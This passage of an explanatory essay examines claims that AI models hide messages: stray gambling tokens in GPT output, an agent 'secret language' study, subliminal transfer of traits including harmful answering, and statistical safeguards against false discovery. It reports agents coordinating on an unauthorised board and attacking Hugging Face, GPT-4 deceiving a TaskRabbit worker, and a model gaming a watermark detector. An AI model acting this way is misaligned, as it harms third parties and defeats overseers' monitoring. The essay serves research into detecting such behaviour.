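About 41% of OpenAI's long Chinese tokens relate to gambling or pornography, although the abstract of the published paper gives the figure as "more than 23%". Both figures are shares of tokens in the vocabulary, not of text in the training data.

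One of the paper's examples is a token that means "everyday lottery", a phrase that appears repeatedly in the logs that users posted in January and February. The paper came out months before the first report from Codex, so nobody could have chosen the example to fit the reports. WRR's critics, by contrast, could never rule out that somebody had chosen names to fit Genesis.

The vocabulary explains which phrases appear but not why any appear. OpenAI introduced it with GPT-4o in May 2024, although this wave of reports began only in 2026. A Japanese user who saw the phrases with GPT-5.3-Codex repeated the task with the previous version and got no Chinese. With the newer version, the phrases appeared only in long sessions.

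爱范儿 suggests that the model sometimes fails to stop. After finishing a title, it should produce a control token that ends the text. If it doesn't, it has to continue with something else, and may pick one of the many tokens it was barely trained on. One title ended with what looks like the model's own working notes, including a reminder to use one to four words of Chinese. Another finished title was followed by a row of plus and hash signs, and the same signs follow a finished sentence in the Japanese user's log.

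The article's other argument, that some titles are related in meaning to the stray words after them, is weaker. For example, it links "happiness" to "entertainment director", and a title about comics to the Kannada word for "picture". It doesn't report how many titles had no such link, and people can connect almost any two words this way.

The Codex logs contain a better example. One stray word is Armenian for "commentary", and another combines the Telugu for "comment" with the English letters "ary". "Commentary" is also the label in front of a tool call in the first log. An exact translation of an expected word leaves much less room for interpretation than a loose association, and it suggests that the model narrowly missed the right token.

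OpenAI could settle the matter by checking which token the model should have produced at each of these points and what probabilities it gave the alternatives. Outsiders could run the same long tasks on models with and without the polluted tokens and count the stray phrases. So far, people have offered only conflicting impressions. 爱范儿 says that models with clean vocabularies have never had the problem, while a forum member replying to *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text* says that Gemini and others have it too.

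The developer with the runaway server found another possible trigger. The trouble stopped after the developer removed two settings, one of which had limited tool calls to zero even though the task required one. The developer conceded that this might be a coincidence.

OpenAI's support team acknowledged the problem in late July and expected a future model to fix it. The phrases became rarer in September, but users were still discussing them in November. Pinheiro, who had considered deliberate sabotage, concluded that his evidence proved neither an attack nor a connection with the vocabulary. His conclusion is fair, though the vocabulary explains the choice of phrases far better than sabotage or advertising does.

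On the Chinese forum LINUX DO, someone who used GPT through an intermediary asked in April whether the lottery advertisements meant that the service had been infected. Others congratulated him, because they took the advertisements, which GPT produced by accident, as proof that he was getting the real model.

### Asking a chatbot to decode the message

Someone who finds strange characters in a chatbot's answer will naturally ask the chatbot what they mean. When the developer with the betting sites did this, ChatGPT treated the Chinese as gibberish and failed to detect any Thai that came after a certain bracket. Google's Gemini had no trouble with either.

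Zhang and colleagues measured this weakness. They asked several OpenAI models to explain polluted and normal Chinese tokens, with DeepSeek-V3 judging the answers, and then asked the models simply to repeat the tokens exactly. These are some of the success rates:

| Model | Explain: normal | Explain: polluted | Repeat: normal | Repeat: polluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.1% | 72.2% | 100% | 100% |
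| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 43.7% | 96.0% | 54.2% |
| o3-mini | 89.0% | 30.7% | 89.6% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2% | 46.2% | 96.7% | 51.7% |

GPT-4-turbo has the older, clean vocabulary, which splits the same phrases into shorter tokens that the model has learned well, so it can repeat them all. The newer models receive each phrase as a single token that they have barely learned, so they are least reliable on the kind of phrase that users want them to explain.

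A model may also give no sign that it can't read a token. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* describes asking GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population". GPT-5 replied with the Malayalam word for "people". The meanings are close, so the model had apparently learned something about the token, but a user who knows neither language would see one mysterious word answered by another and could easily mistake this for a code.

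Even a model that can read the text may make it look more coherent than it is. Gemini gave the developer a list of 15 phrases with a meaning for each. It left out loose bits of grammar, such as an unfinished "the lottery is". It explained the character for Guangdong at the end of a lottery's name as the Guangdong version of that lottery, and described another fragment as "likely a brand or company name". Most of the translations are useful, and the phrases do come from gambling sites. But the list looks much more like a deliberate advertisement than the original jumble of fragments, half of which may be accidents of how the vocabulary was cut.

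The wording of the question can cause a similar problem. If a user asks "What are you secretly telling me with these symbols?", the model is likely to supply a secret. That answer becomes part of the conversation, and the model builds on it when the user asks for more. Drosnin had to search the Torah for words himself, but a chatbot can write the message, explain the code and confirm the user's interpretation. Its explanation of its earlier output is newly generated text and may have nothing to do with what produced the symbols. It is still understandable to be impressed by such an explanation, because asking the author is usually a good way to find out what a text means.

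Researchers could measure the effect by giving a model random letters, ordinary text and text with a planted message, and asking about each with both neutral and leading questions. The number of messages it reports in the random letters would show how much it makes up, and the difference between its answers to the neutral and leading questions would show how much the wording contributes.

Asking a second chatbot helps only if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. GPT-4o, o3-mini and GPT-4.1 use the same vocabulary and fail on the same kinds of tokens, so agreement between them is much weaker evidence than agreement between three independent readers. A person who reads Chinese would have been a better choice for checking the gambling phrases.

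## Claims by laboratories about agent dialects and traits hidden in data

Unlike ordinary users of ChatGPT, a laboratory that studies its own agents or trains its own models can keep every message, look inside the model, and rerun the whole experiment with one setting changed. WRR had only one Genesis to study. But laboratories still choose what to count, what to call it, and how often to repeat the experiment, so their findings can have the same faults as the 1994 study.

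### Eight worlds with ten agents each

In September 2026, Emergence, a company in New York, published the report behind the stories about a secret language. *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) describes an experiment in eight simulated worlds, each with ten agents and the same rules. Seven worlds each ran on a single model, and the eighth ran on a mixture. The experiment lasted 16 days, though the world that used Grok 4.3 collapsed on the fourth day.

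According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), the agents also had a central bank and a reputation system, which gave them more reason than usual to talk about trust. Much of their new vocabulary is about trust. In the mixed world, a "cold read" was a check by an agent with no stake in the outcome (1,472 uses). Agents running on Claude wrote "name-first" when they attached their own name to a claim and took responsibility for it (1,065 uses). In the GPT world, a "clean null" was a verified absence of a signal, which the agents treated as evidence in its own right (863 uses).

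The platform's design makes it easy for a phrase to persist. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the company's first experiment, reports that each agent has a record of past events, a diary that it writes and later rereads, and notes on its relations with every other agent. Language models tend to continue in the style of text they have just read, so an agent that puts a striking phrase in its diary is likely to use it again days later.

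Fernández de Lis reports that "ledger remembers who" occurred nearly 5,000 times, while SmarterArticles gives more than 5,000 for "the ledger remembers". The two may have counted slightly different strings. If all these uses came from one world, its ten agents averaged about 31 uses each per day. But the uses aren't independent, because many may be copies of earlier ones. A single agent that kept copying its own diary could reach 5,000 without any convention. The number of agents who adopted the phrase, and whether they reacted to it appropriately, would be better evidence of a convention than the total.

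Another difficulty is that the ten agents in a world that ran on a single model had the same habits, so several of them might have come up with a phrase separately, much as Fable 5.1 kept choosing city skylines when people asked it to hide messages in pictures. Baronchelli describes one agent introducing an expression and others adopting it, which fits a spreading convention, but a comparison with ten isolated copies would show how much of the spread was imitation. The mixed world is more convincing because its agents did not all share one model's habits.

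### How many messages were unintelligible

The figure that drew most attention was the share of messages the researchers could not understand. According to Fernández de Lis, it rose within days to almost 55% in the Gemini world, 50% in the GPT world and over 40% in the Claude world. It reached 20% in the DeepSeek world and stayed below 5% in the Qwen and Mistral worlds for almost the entire experiment. SmarterArticles traces "the ledger remembers" to an agent running on a Mistral model. If that agent was in the Mistral world, the most famous phrase of the supposed secret language comes from a world whose messages the researchers could nearly always understand.

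Percentages like these depend heavily on how "unintelligible" is defined. Suppose a typical message contains ten phrases, and one phrase in twenty is a coinage that the reader doesn't know. If a single unknown phrase makes a message unintelligible, the share of unintelligible messages is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. If it takes two unknown phrases, the share is 9%, and if it takes three, it is 1%, even though the agents' language is the same in each case. Someone who chose the definition after reading the transcripts would have as much freedom as the compiler of WRR's list of names.

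The share also depends on how much the reader already knows. One Claude agent wrote of "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". This sounds like nonsense, but a reader who knows that "cold hands" are independent reviewers can work out that the paper survived three reviews and improved with each. SmarterArticles calls such language compression, not a cipher. A new employee reading a hospital's internal messages would also fail to understand many of them, so the Emergence figures would mean more if the same readers had also judged messages between human colleagues.

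Compression doesn't explain all the messages that people found unintelligible. Baronchelli notes that some used technical jargon with no clear referent. These may have had no meaning to recover, but a count of messages that people can't understand includes both these and the ones that the other agents understood.

Emergence ran each world once. New phrases caught on in several worlds with different models, so the general finding is unlikely to be a fluke of one run. The ranking of the models is much less secure, because it rests on one population per model. A second Gemini world might reach 20% or 70%. It would also receive different news and weather, since the platform feeds the agents live real-world data, although Akkil and colleagues point out that experimenters can turn this off. As of 23 September, according to SmarterArticles, Emergence had announced the full transcripts but not yet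 released them, so outsiders could not recount the messages using their own definition.

### Secret codes in the headlines

*Science* and the *Guardian* both covered the experiment. According to SmarterArticles, the *Guardian* showed the transcripts to Tony Thorne, who directs a slang archive at King's College London, and they reminded him of *Finnegans Wake*. Satya Nitta, a co-founder of Emergence, warned that people may be able to observe agents without being able to understand them. This is a fair concern even if the agents aren't hiding anything.

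Some headlines went much further. *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (Tech Times UK, 2026) calls the same phrases "shared slang" in its summary. The headline of Fernández de Lis's article claimed that the agents wanted to "shut humans out", although the article explains what several of the phrases mean. Euronews wrote that up to half of the messages became unintelligible, which is about right for the worst worlds but ten times too high for the most readable ones.

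Baronchelli denies that the experiment showed the agents were deliberately hiding anything. Showing that would require evidence of their purpose, such as messages that became more obscure when the agents believed people were reading, or a diary entry that mentioned a wish to avoid being understood. Obscurity alone is poor evidence of concealment, because a peculiar phrase that appears thousands of times attracts attention.

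Researchers at Facebook trained two programs to negotiate with each other but did not reward them for keeping to normal English, and the programs drifted into repetitive strings of words. The researchers then changed the training to keep the language readable. In 2017, news reports wrongly said that Facebook had shut down an AI in alarm because it had invented a secret language. According to SmarterArticles, Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, spent a good deal of effort correcting the story.

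The modest claim, that groups of agents develop shared expressions, has support from experiments designed to test it. In 2006 Baronchelli and his colleagues published a model, the Naming Game, in which simple simulated agents meet in pairs, propose names for a thing and remember what worked. The agents eventually settle on one name, although none of them sees the whole group. In 2015 he and Damon Centola paired up human volunteers, showed each pair the same face, and rewarded them if they gave it the same name. When anyone could be paired with anyone else, one name spread through the whole group. A later version with language models also produced shared names. City St George's reports in *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help* that this held for four different models, and that a small committed minority could move the group towards a new name.

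In these experiments, the researchers decided in advance what would count as a convention, because the players had to name the same thing and their answers either matched or didn't. Emergence had no such task, so it is much easier to find a convention somewhere in its 850,000 model calls. Still, the Naming Game gives good reason to expect one.

*GlossoGen* (2026) comes closer to a test of when agents stop writing readable English. Its agents had to complete a task over several rounds, with either 2,000 or 150 seconds of time. Some groups also had a "postmortem" stage. To measure how far the messages departed from English, the experimenters used an older language model, GPT-2, which had learned from English text, and calculated the perplexity:

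```
perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × sum of ln p(i), for i from 1 to N )
```

Here N is the number of tokens in the message and p(i) is the probability GPT-2 assigns to the i-th token given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Less predictable text has a higher perplexity.

Agents with plenty of time stayed close to English because they had no need to depart from it. Under time pressure, the messages in successful runs became very strange, and *GlossoGen* predicts that most people would struggle to decode them without a lot of time and context. Even with the postmortem, agents with little time failed in most runs.

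Perplexity is a crude measure, because spelling mistakes, computer code and meaningless strings also raise it. But a program applies it to every message in the same way, so nobody decides case by case which messages look alien. The experiment also suggests that the odd language could develop because short messages save time, whether or not humans read them.

### How a trait gets from the teacher to the student

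The evidence for subliminal learning is better than the evidence for a hidden language, though subliminal learning sounds at least as strange. Cloud and colleagues found that a student model picked up its teacher's favourite animal from lists of numbers the teacher had generated, and most later experiments follow the same steps. Researchers give the teacher an instruction such as "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." A program discards every list that contains anything except numbers in the right format, and the student never sees the instruction.

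This design leaves little room for the faults of the 1994 study. The experimenters name the animal before the teacher writes any numbers, so nobody can search the student's answers for anything unusual. The filter is mechanical. The student whose teacher had no favourite animal shows what happens without the connection, as WRR's random re-pairings did. If anyone suspects that the result came from luck in one set of numbers, the teacher can write a new set in an afternoon.

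Cloud and colleagues also tested a more worrying trait, the tendency to give harmful answers. A teacher model with this trait wrote worked solutions to problems, and the researchers filtered out anything that looked bad. A student model trained on the rest began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* reports that control students with well-behaved teachers did not, so training on worked solutions was not enough to cause the effect.

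A simplified calculation explains why teacher and student need to start from the same or closely matched models. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount u. When both models continue a list of numbers, their outputs differ by about Ju, where J is a table of derivatives that gives the effect of each weight on each output. A small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by

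```
change = η × JᵀJu
```

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and u is η × |Ju|², which is never negative. By imitating the teacher's numbers, the student therefore also moves towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them, and whatever makes the teacher like cats may come along. If the student starts from unrelated weights, its table of derivatives is different from the teacher's, and the overlap could just as well be negative.

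In the experiments with animals, however, the teacher usually has the same weights as the student and differs only in its instruction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains this case. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal state as it processes text. The researchers calculated one by comparing the teacher's internal states with and without the instruction to love a particular animal. Adding this vector to an untrained model produced much the same behaviour as subliminal learning. When they removed the vector from the teacher but kept the instruction, the trait mostly failed to transfer. The vector is therefore very likely part of the cause, not just a correlate.

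### Counting students, not answers

Asking a model the same question many times can make such results look stronger than they are. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained three student models on numbers from a teacher that hated cats, then asked each student 250 times which animal it hated. On average, the students named a cat in 20% of their answers, while the original model never did. But one student named a cat in 60% of its answers, and the other two in less than 1%. The experiment therefore produced three independent observations, two of which show almost no transfer, and treating the 750 answers as independent would make the transfer seem certain.

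In their first preprints, WRR made a related mistake by treating distances that shared an appellation as independent. Nief and colleagues were more careful. They had the teacher write six separate collections of numbers for each experiment and found that the choice of collection affected the result much more than randomness in training did. The number of collections is therefore a better guide to the amount of evidence than the number of answers, which was 5,000 per student.

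### The LoRA result

Nief and colleagues then varied the training method. LoRA builds its correction to the original weights W₀ from two smaller tables, B and A:

```
W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA
```

The number α sets the strength of the correction. The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and it limits how complicated the correction can be. A table of 3,000 by 3,000 weights has 9 million entries, but a correction of rank 8 needs 8 × (3,000 + 3,000) = 48,000 numbers, and one of rank 256 needs about 1.5 million.

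The effect is weak at very low LoRA ranks, strengthens as the rank increases, and then weakens. A love of cats transferred best at rank 8, and a love of eagles at rank 64. A love of dolphins did not transfer at any rank, and no animal preference transferred without LoRA.

It also depended on the system prompt, a short text that developers put before every conversation. The default prompt for the small Qwen model in these experiments begins "You are Qwen". Nief and colleagues trained some students with that prompt and others with one that begins "You are ChatGPT". The table shows how often the students of a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned a wolf. Without any fine-tuning, the model mentioned one 8.9% of the time.

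| Rank | Trained and tested as Qwen | Trained as Qwen, tested without a prompt | Trained and tested as ChatGPT | Trained as ChatGPT, tested as Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% | 61.0% | 1.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% | 97.9% | 0.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% | 95.7% | 0.7% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 10.8% | 36.0% | 0.3% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% | 17.9% | 0.6% |

A student can therefore mention wolves very often under one prompt and almost never under another. The figures in the last column are far below 8.9%, so fine-tuning on numbers can apparently make mentions of wolves rarer as well. This makes a student that learned from a neutral teacher's numbers a better standard for comparison than an untrained model.

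The researchers traced the dependence on the prompt to particular words by switching the LoRA correction on or off at each token. When they left it on only at the word "Qwen", most of the effect remained for cats and eagles. The effect vanished when they left it on everywhere except at that word. "Qwen" had appeared before every list of numbers in the student's training data, and training had evidently tied the teacher's bias to it.

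### Does a fragile effect mean an error?

Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an "artifact" of LoRA, which can mean either a false result from a faulty measurement or a real effect that one technique produces. Their data support the second meaning. An effect that appears at moderate settings and disappears at low or high ones is still real, but researchers shouldn't claim that it appears at every setting.

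Critics counted the fragility of WRR's result as evidence against it. Cloud and colleagues' result is fragile too, but this is more acceptable, partly because some changes to their settings make the effect much stronger. Nearly every small change to WRR's experiment weakened the result, as one would expect if somebody had tuned it. In the open Qwen model, Cloud and colleagues used rank 8 and the standard prompt. Raising the rank to 32 more than doubles the figure for wolves. Keeping rank 8 but replacing "Qwen" with "Claude" in the prompt raises it from 20.8% to 65.6%, and with the ChatGPT prompt it reaches 97.9%. Someone tuning the settings to make the effect look as strong as possible would hardly have chosen rank 8 and the standard prompt.

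This argument is weaker for cats, for which rank 8 is the best setting. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in this model only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. These could be the ones that suit rank 8, so they are not a fair sample of what transfers. The later experiments with other ranks mostly strengthened the case for the effect, by finding it for animals where it had seemed absent.

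Another reason is that other experiments have reproduced the pattern of dependence. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), AI research agents studied subliminal learning and found that transfer showed the same rise and fall as rank increased. At rank 128, a student with LoRA corrections in all its layers had lost much of its preference for cats, but the preference came back when the agents limited the corrections to the first 14 layers. Changes in the later layers therefore seem to have interfered with the transfer, which the high rank alone did not prevent.

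Whether the effect needs LoRA at all is less certain. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* agrees with Nief and colleagues that the trait transfers only with low-rank training. But Amjith and colleagues report that cat students still showed some effect after training that changed all the weights. They used a different Qwen model and ten times as many lists of numbers, and they measured the effect in pictures instead of answers, so the results don't directly contradict each other. The amount of data could well matter, because in their experiments the average shift in the students' internal representations was about seven times larger with 100,000 lists than with 10,000, the number Nief and colleagues used.

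Even if the effect needs LoRA, it would still matter in practice, because companies that let customers fine-tune models often use this method. The limits do rule out some alarming interpretations, since a trait can't pass between just any two models through just any text, and in the open models a developer can often stop it by changing the prompt. Nief and colleagues did not test traits such as a tendency to give harmful answers, so we don't know whether these are as easy to stop.

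### From numbers to pictures

Amjith and colleagues used a model that processes both text and images. They trained students on numbers alone, then showed each one 160 unrelated pictures of clouds and other scenes. In 53 of 56 students, the internal representations of these pictures had moved towards those of pictures of the teacher's favourite thing.

They next put the students into Qwen-Image, an image generator that uses this same model to read the user's description. Replacing the original with a cat student made the request "My favorite cute creature." produce a cat 8.9 percentage points more often. Gains were similar for other animals, but the requests were different: "A creature of the night." for owls, "A spotted animal." for leopards and "A predator." for tigers. If the researchers chose the wording for each animal after seeing which worked best, these gains overstate the effect.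 Another test doesn't have this problem, because it combined four requests about a loved animal and four about a hated one. The cat students raised the share of cats by 16.5 points on the first four and 25.2 on the others.

Students of a teacher that loved cats also named cats more often in response to "The animal I hate the most." When students of a teacher that hated cats were asked which animal they loved, they named a cat in 39% of their answers, compared with 42% for students of the cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. With cats, the numbers had apparently passed on the subject but not the attitude. With the colour crimson, the attitude seems to have passed on too. Students of a teacher that loved crimson named it as their favourite 65% of the time, against 3% for students of a teacher that hated it. The usual description of subliminal learning, that a student inherits its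 teacher's preferences, is therefore accurate in some cases and overstated in others. Experiments that use only teachers with a favourite can't distinguish the two.

Amjith and colleagues also tried to find the hidden trait without asking the student anything. Their "weight lens" measures how strongly the student's LoRA correction pushes the model towards each of 12,688 English words. The correct word came first for 24 of 30 students. By chance, a given student's correct word should come first about once in 12,688 attempts. In five of the six failures, the student's animal was the cat and the top word was "kitten". In the other, the student's colour was teal and the top word was "turquoise". The researchers counted "kitten" as a miss, though Drosnin would surely have accepted it.

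The lens always puts some word at the top, even for a student with no trait, just as DALL-E 2 drew a picture for every nonsense word. The researchers therefore compared the scores with those of ten students whose teachers had no favourite. A threshold that caught 90% of the students with a trait flagged none of these ten. That is encouraging, but ten controls is a small sample. A method that wrongly flagged one neutral student in four would still flag none of the ten about 6% of the time.

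The lens also worked at high ranks, placing the correct trait among the top three of 30 options for all 12 students tested at rank 256. So a student's correction can contain a clear trace of the teacher's trait at a rank where the student's answers may hardly show it.

### The message board

In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a security evaluation exchanged messages on a board that nobody had authorised, and some 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) relates, outside investigators established this from records of what the agents had written and done, not from a search for patterns in ordinary text. Records of this kind may become less informative, because OpenAI has found the reasoning of its newer Astra model harder to monitor than that of earlier models, according to Eadicicco (2026),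 in *What happens if AI agents start speaking their own language?*

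## Safeguards for claims that a model hides information

The investigators of OpenAI's message board could read what the agents had written to one another. Most claims about hidden information start with much less, often a single pattern that somebody noticed in ordinary output. A user with a screenshot and a laboratory with its own data can make the same mistakes, so the same standard should apply to both. Each safeguard in this table prevents a particular error:

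| Safeguard | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| A dated plan that names the decoding rule | Choosing the rule, or the words that count, after seeing the text |
| Fresh output from the same model | Testing an idea on the text that suggested it |
| Negative controls | Taking a pattern for a message when ordinary text contains it just as often |
| Positive controls | Ruling out a message with a procedure that could never have found one |
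| A count of everything tried | Reporting the successes and forgetting the failures |
| Reported variations | Relying on a result that depends on one particular choice |
| Blind decoding | Reading the expected message into the text |
| Released prompts, transcripts and code | Overlooking hints to the model, or mistakes that outsiders could find |
| An independent re-run | Trusting a result that comes from one team's software, account or wishes |
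| An intervention that should remove the effect | Naming the wrong cause |

A plan has to be specific enough for a stranger to carry it out. "The model hides warnings" is too vague, but "the first letters of consecutive paragraphs, read downwards, spell one of these 50 words" would do. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists details that matter for language models, such as the exact model version, the full wording of every prompt, the settings that control randomness, and how refusals will be handled. Vaccaro also asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Trying fifteen prompts before settling on one isn't necessarily wrong, but the researcher may have chosen that one because it gave the expected result.

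Vaccaro shows why the count matters with an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen. She ran it in 2,430 versions, varying the model, the instructions, the questions and the treatment of extreme answers. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the opposite. A researcher could pick three models that happened to agree and present them as proof of a robust result. Agreement across variations is therefore convincing only if the researcher reports every variation tried. Publishing the code doesn't solve this problem, because others can repeat the final version but can't see the earlier ones.

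The case for blind decoding and complete transcripts is older than language models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares recent research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. But researchers recorded the signs that impressed them and didn't work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then documented every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and discovered from the videos that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Someone who keeps asking a chatbot about secret warnings can likewise prompt it to produce them without meaning to.

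Released prompts would have helped outsiders assess a well-known story about GPT-4. OpenAI reported that the model tried to get a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a test designed to keep out computer programs. The model pretended to be blind. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. Because the prompts and the transcript are not public, outsiders can't tell whether the researcher also encouraged it to lie.

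An intervention tests a supposed cause by removing it. When researchers removed a steering vector from a teacher model, its trait mostly stopped passing to the student. To test an agent dialect, an experimenter could replace a coined phrase with a random one and check whether the receiving agents make more mistakes. If they do, the phrase carried information. According to Baronchelli, words like HOLD and VETO had practical force on the OpenAI agents' message board, so replacing them should have a clear effect.

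### A chatbot that spells warnings

Suppose a user says that the first letters of a chatbot's paragraphs spell warnings such as HELP, STOP and LIES. The user has saved 2,000 answers, each with ten paragraphs. A four-letter word can start at any of the first seven paragraphs, which gives 14,000 places to look. Assume that each letter of a word has a 1 in 15 chance of matching the first letter of a paragraph. This is better than 1 in 26 because English words begin with some letters far more often than others. If 50 different words would count as warnings, then

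```
expected hits = 2,000 × 7 × 50 × (1/15)^4 = 13.8
```

The user should therefore find about 14 warnings even if the chatbot hides nothing. Screenshots of those 14 would look alarming if posted together, because readers wouldn't see the other 1,986 answers.

The number grows quickly if the user is flexible. Reading upwards as well as downwards, and trying every second or third paragraph, gives 24 places per answer instead of 7, and about 47 hits. Each three-letter word on the list, such as SOS or RUN, adds nearly five hits.

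Literary scholars have the same problem with acrostics, which are words formed by the first letters of lines or paragraphs. Some critics believe Vergil deliberately spelled MARS, the Roman god of war, in the middle of the *Aeneid*, and they point to words for war in the same passage. If each of the four letters begins 1 in 15 lines, MARS has just under a one in five chance of appearing by accident somewhere in the poem's nearly 10,000 lines. A critic who would accept any of 50 equally likely words should expect to find about ten by accident.

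*AcrosticSleuth* (Fedchin, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that ranks possible acrostics by comparing how likely the letters are in ordinary language with how likely they are as random initials. The program ranked MARS very low, mainly because the word is so short. It also discovered that the initials of the first 14 paragraphs of *The Elements of Law*, by the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, spell THOMAS OF HOBBES. If each letter had a 1 in 15 chance of matching, these 14 letters would appear in a given place by chance about once in 29 quadrillion tries. In the English texts on the website Wikisource, the program found 11 acrostics that the site had not marked, the shortest of them seven letters long. One warning as long as Hobbes's signature would be far better evidence than 14 short ones.

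The user got the idea from the saved answers, so testing it requires 2,000 new ones. Before generating them, the user should publish a plan that specifies the version of the chatbot, the questions, the 50 words, the direction of reading and the definition of a paragraph, including whether headings and list items count. The questions should be ordinary, because some models can distinguish a test from everyday use. Each question should go into a new conversation with the chatbot's memory switched off, in case earlier conversations have made it more likely to talk about warnings.

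The plan also sets a threshold of 28 hits. With an average of 13.8, chance would produce at least that many in about one test out of 1,900. The test becomes more sensitive if the user names a single word. HELP alone should appear by chance an average of only 0.28 times in 2,000 answers, so four hits would be enough. Chance would produce that many in about one test out of 5,000.

These figures depend on the rough estimate of 1 in 15, and they treat the first letters as independent. To avoid both assumptions, the user can shuffle the paragraphs within each answer and count the words again. Shuffling keeps every first letter but destroys any message in their order. If the original order contains 31 hits and only 4 of 9,999 shuffles contain at least as many, the permutation rank is 5 in 10,000.

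Even this wouldn't prove that the chatbot is sending warnings, because paragraphs have a natural order. A recipe might tell the reader to heat the oil, add the onions, turn down the flame and eat the result with bread. The first letters of these steps spell HATE, and shuffled recipes would spell it less often. A second negative control, using another company's chatbot, can detect this. That chatbot would probably put the steps in the same order, so its answers to the same questions should contain about as many warnings.

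The user can distinguish the two explanations more directly by changing "Add the onions" to "Put in the onions" and letting the chatbot continue. If the order of the recipe explains the pattern, the next paragraph should still begin with "Turn". If the chatbot was spelling HATE, a T should become less likely. When a model's weights are public, anyone can compare the exact probability of a T before and after the change.

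The test also needs a positive control, because failing to find a message means little unless the test can detect one that is known to be there. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation*, told 14 language models to answer questions so that the first letters of their sentences spelled a specified string. A program that was given the string then scored each answer. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers, the program caught all the answers from Gemini 3 Pro, 99.8% from Claude Opus 4.5 and 98.3% from GPT-5.4. It caught only 24.5% from a small Qwen model, which was bad at following the instruction.

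People should also examine the hits. When Liu and colleagues trained the Qwen model by rewarding it for a high score, the detection rate rose to 99.4%. But the model had learned to split words and add strange formatting so that the right letters appeared where the program checked for them. A careless definition of a paragraph could produce false hits in a similar way.

The user can plant warnings in some answers to find out how many the test would miss. If a chatbot hid a warning in 1% of its answers, there would be about 20 extra hits, and the total would reach 28 about 86% of the time. If it hid a warning in only one answer out of 1,000, there would be only two extra hits, and the test would almost certainly miss them. A negative result can therefore rule out frequent warnings but not rare ones.

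This version of the test needs no interpretation, because a program can count the words. If the user claims that the initials convey warnings in some looser way, people have to judge the initials. These readers should receive original answers, shuffled answers and answers with planted warnings, mixed together and unlabelled, and write down every message they find. If they find as many messages in the shuffled answers as in the originals, they are reading the warnings into the text.

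### How a model differs from Genesis

Nobody could run this test on Genesis, because there is no way to generate a new sample of the text. A chatbot can produce new answers cheaply, but this also makes it easier for researchers to run searches they don't report. Horton and colleagues see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that such experiments need preregistration even more, because researchers can keep trying until something works.

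Models also change, unlike the text of Genesis. A company can withdraw a model or alter its behaviour without renaming it, so Vaccaro recommends archiving every input and output. A model may also respond differently if the prompt looks like a test, so finding no hidden messages in an artificial setting doesn't rule them out in ordinary use.

A company can check a model's weights and logs, but nobody can now establish what Havlin knew when he chose the rabbis' names.

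The most important difference from the Bible codes is that models can hide messages. A chatbot needs only an instruction or suitable training to put a hidden signal in its answer, whereas a code in Genesis would have required an author who knew about rabbis born many centuries later. In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning used such instructions to catch reviewers who had let a language model write their reviews. Liu and colleagues report that the organisers detected 795 of these reviews, about 1% of the total.

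A claim about a model therefore starts with a higher prior, which is the probability one gives it before seeing the evidence. Bayes' rule describes how the evidence changes the odds:

```
odds afterwards = odds before × (probability of the evidence with a message
                                 / probability of the evidence without one)
```

The same evidence can reasonably convince someone that a model's output contains a hidden message but not that Genesis does, because the two claims can have different prior probabilities. Suppose the evidence is 1,000 times more probable with a message than without. A claim with a prior of 1 in 1,000 is then about as likely to be true as false, while a claim with a prior of one in a billion still has a probability of only about one in a million.

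Each claim needs its own prior. Models can write acrostics on request, but that doesn't make it likely that a model has begun to spell out warnings unprompted. Some kinds of message are also much harder to hide than others. When Liu and colleagues told 14 models to favour a particular set of tokens, their program detected the pattern in at most 12% of any model's answers, although special training raised this to over 90% for two small models.

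### How often an alarm is right

The prior also determines how far to trust a program that screens many transcripts. Suppose 1 in 1,000 transcripts contains hidden information, and the program flags 95% of these but also 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 transcripts, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 that contain hidden information and wrongly flag 999 of the other 99,900. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged transcripts, or about 9%, would contain hidden information. It is easy to expect a figure nearer 95% if one forgets how many transcripts contain none, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

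The result changes enormously with the number of transcripts that really hide something:

| Transcripts that hide something | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
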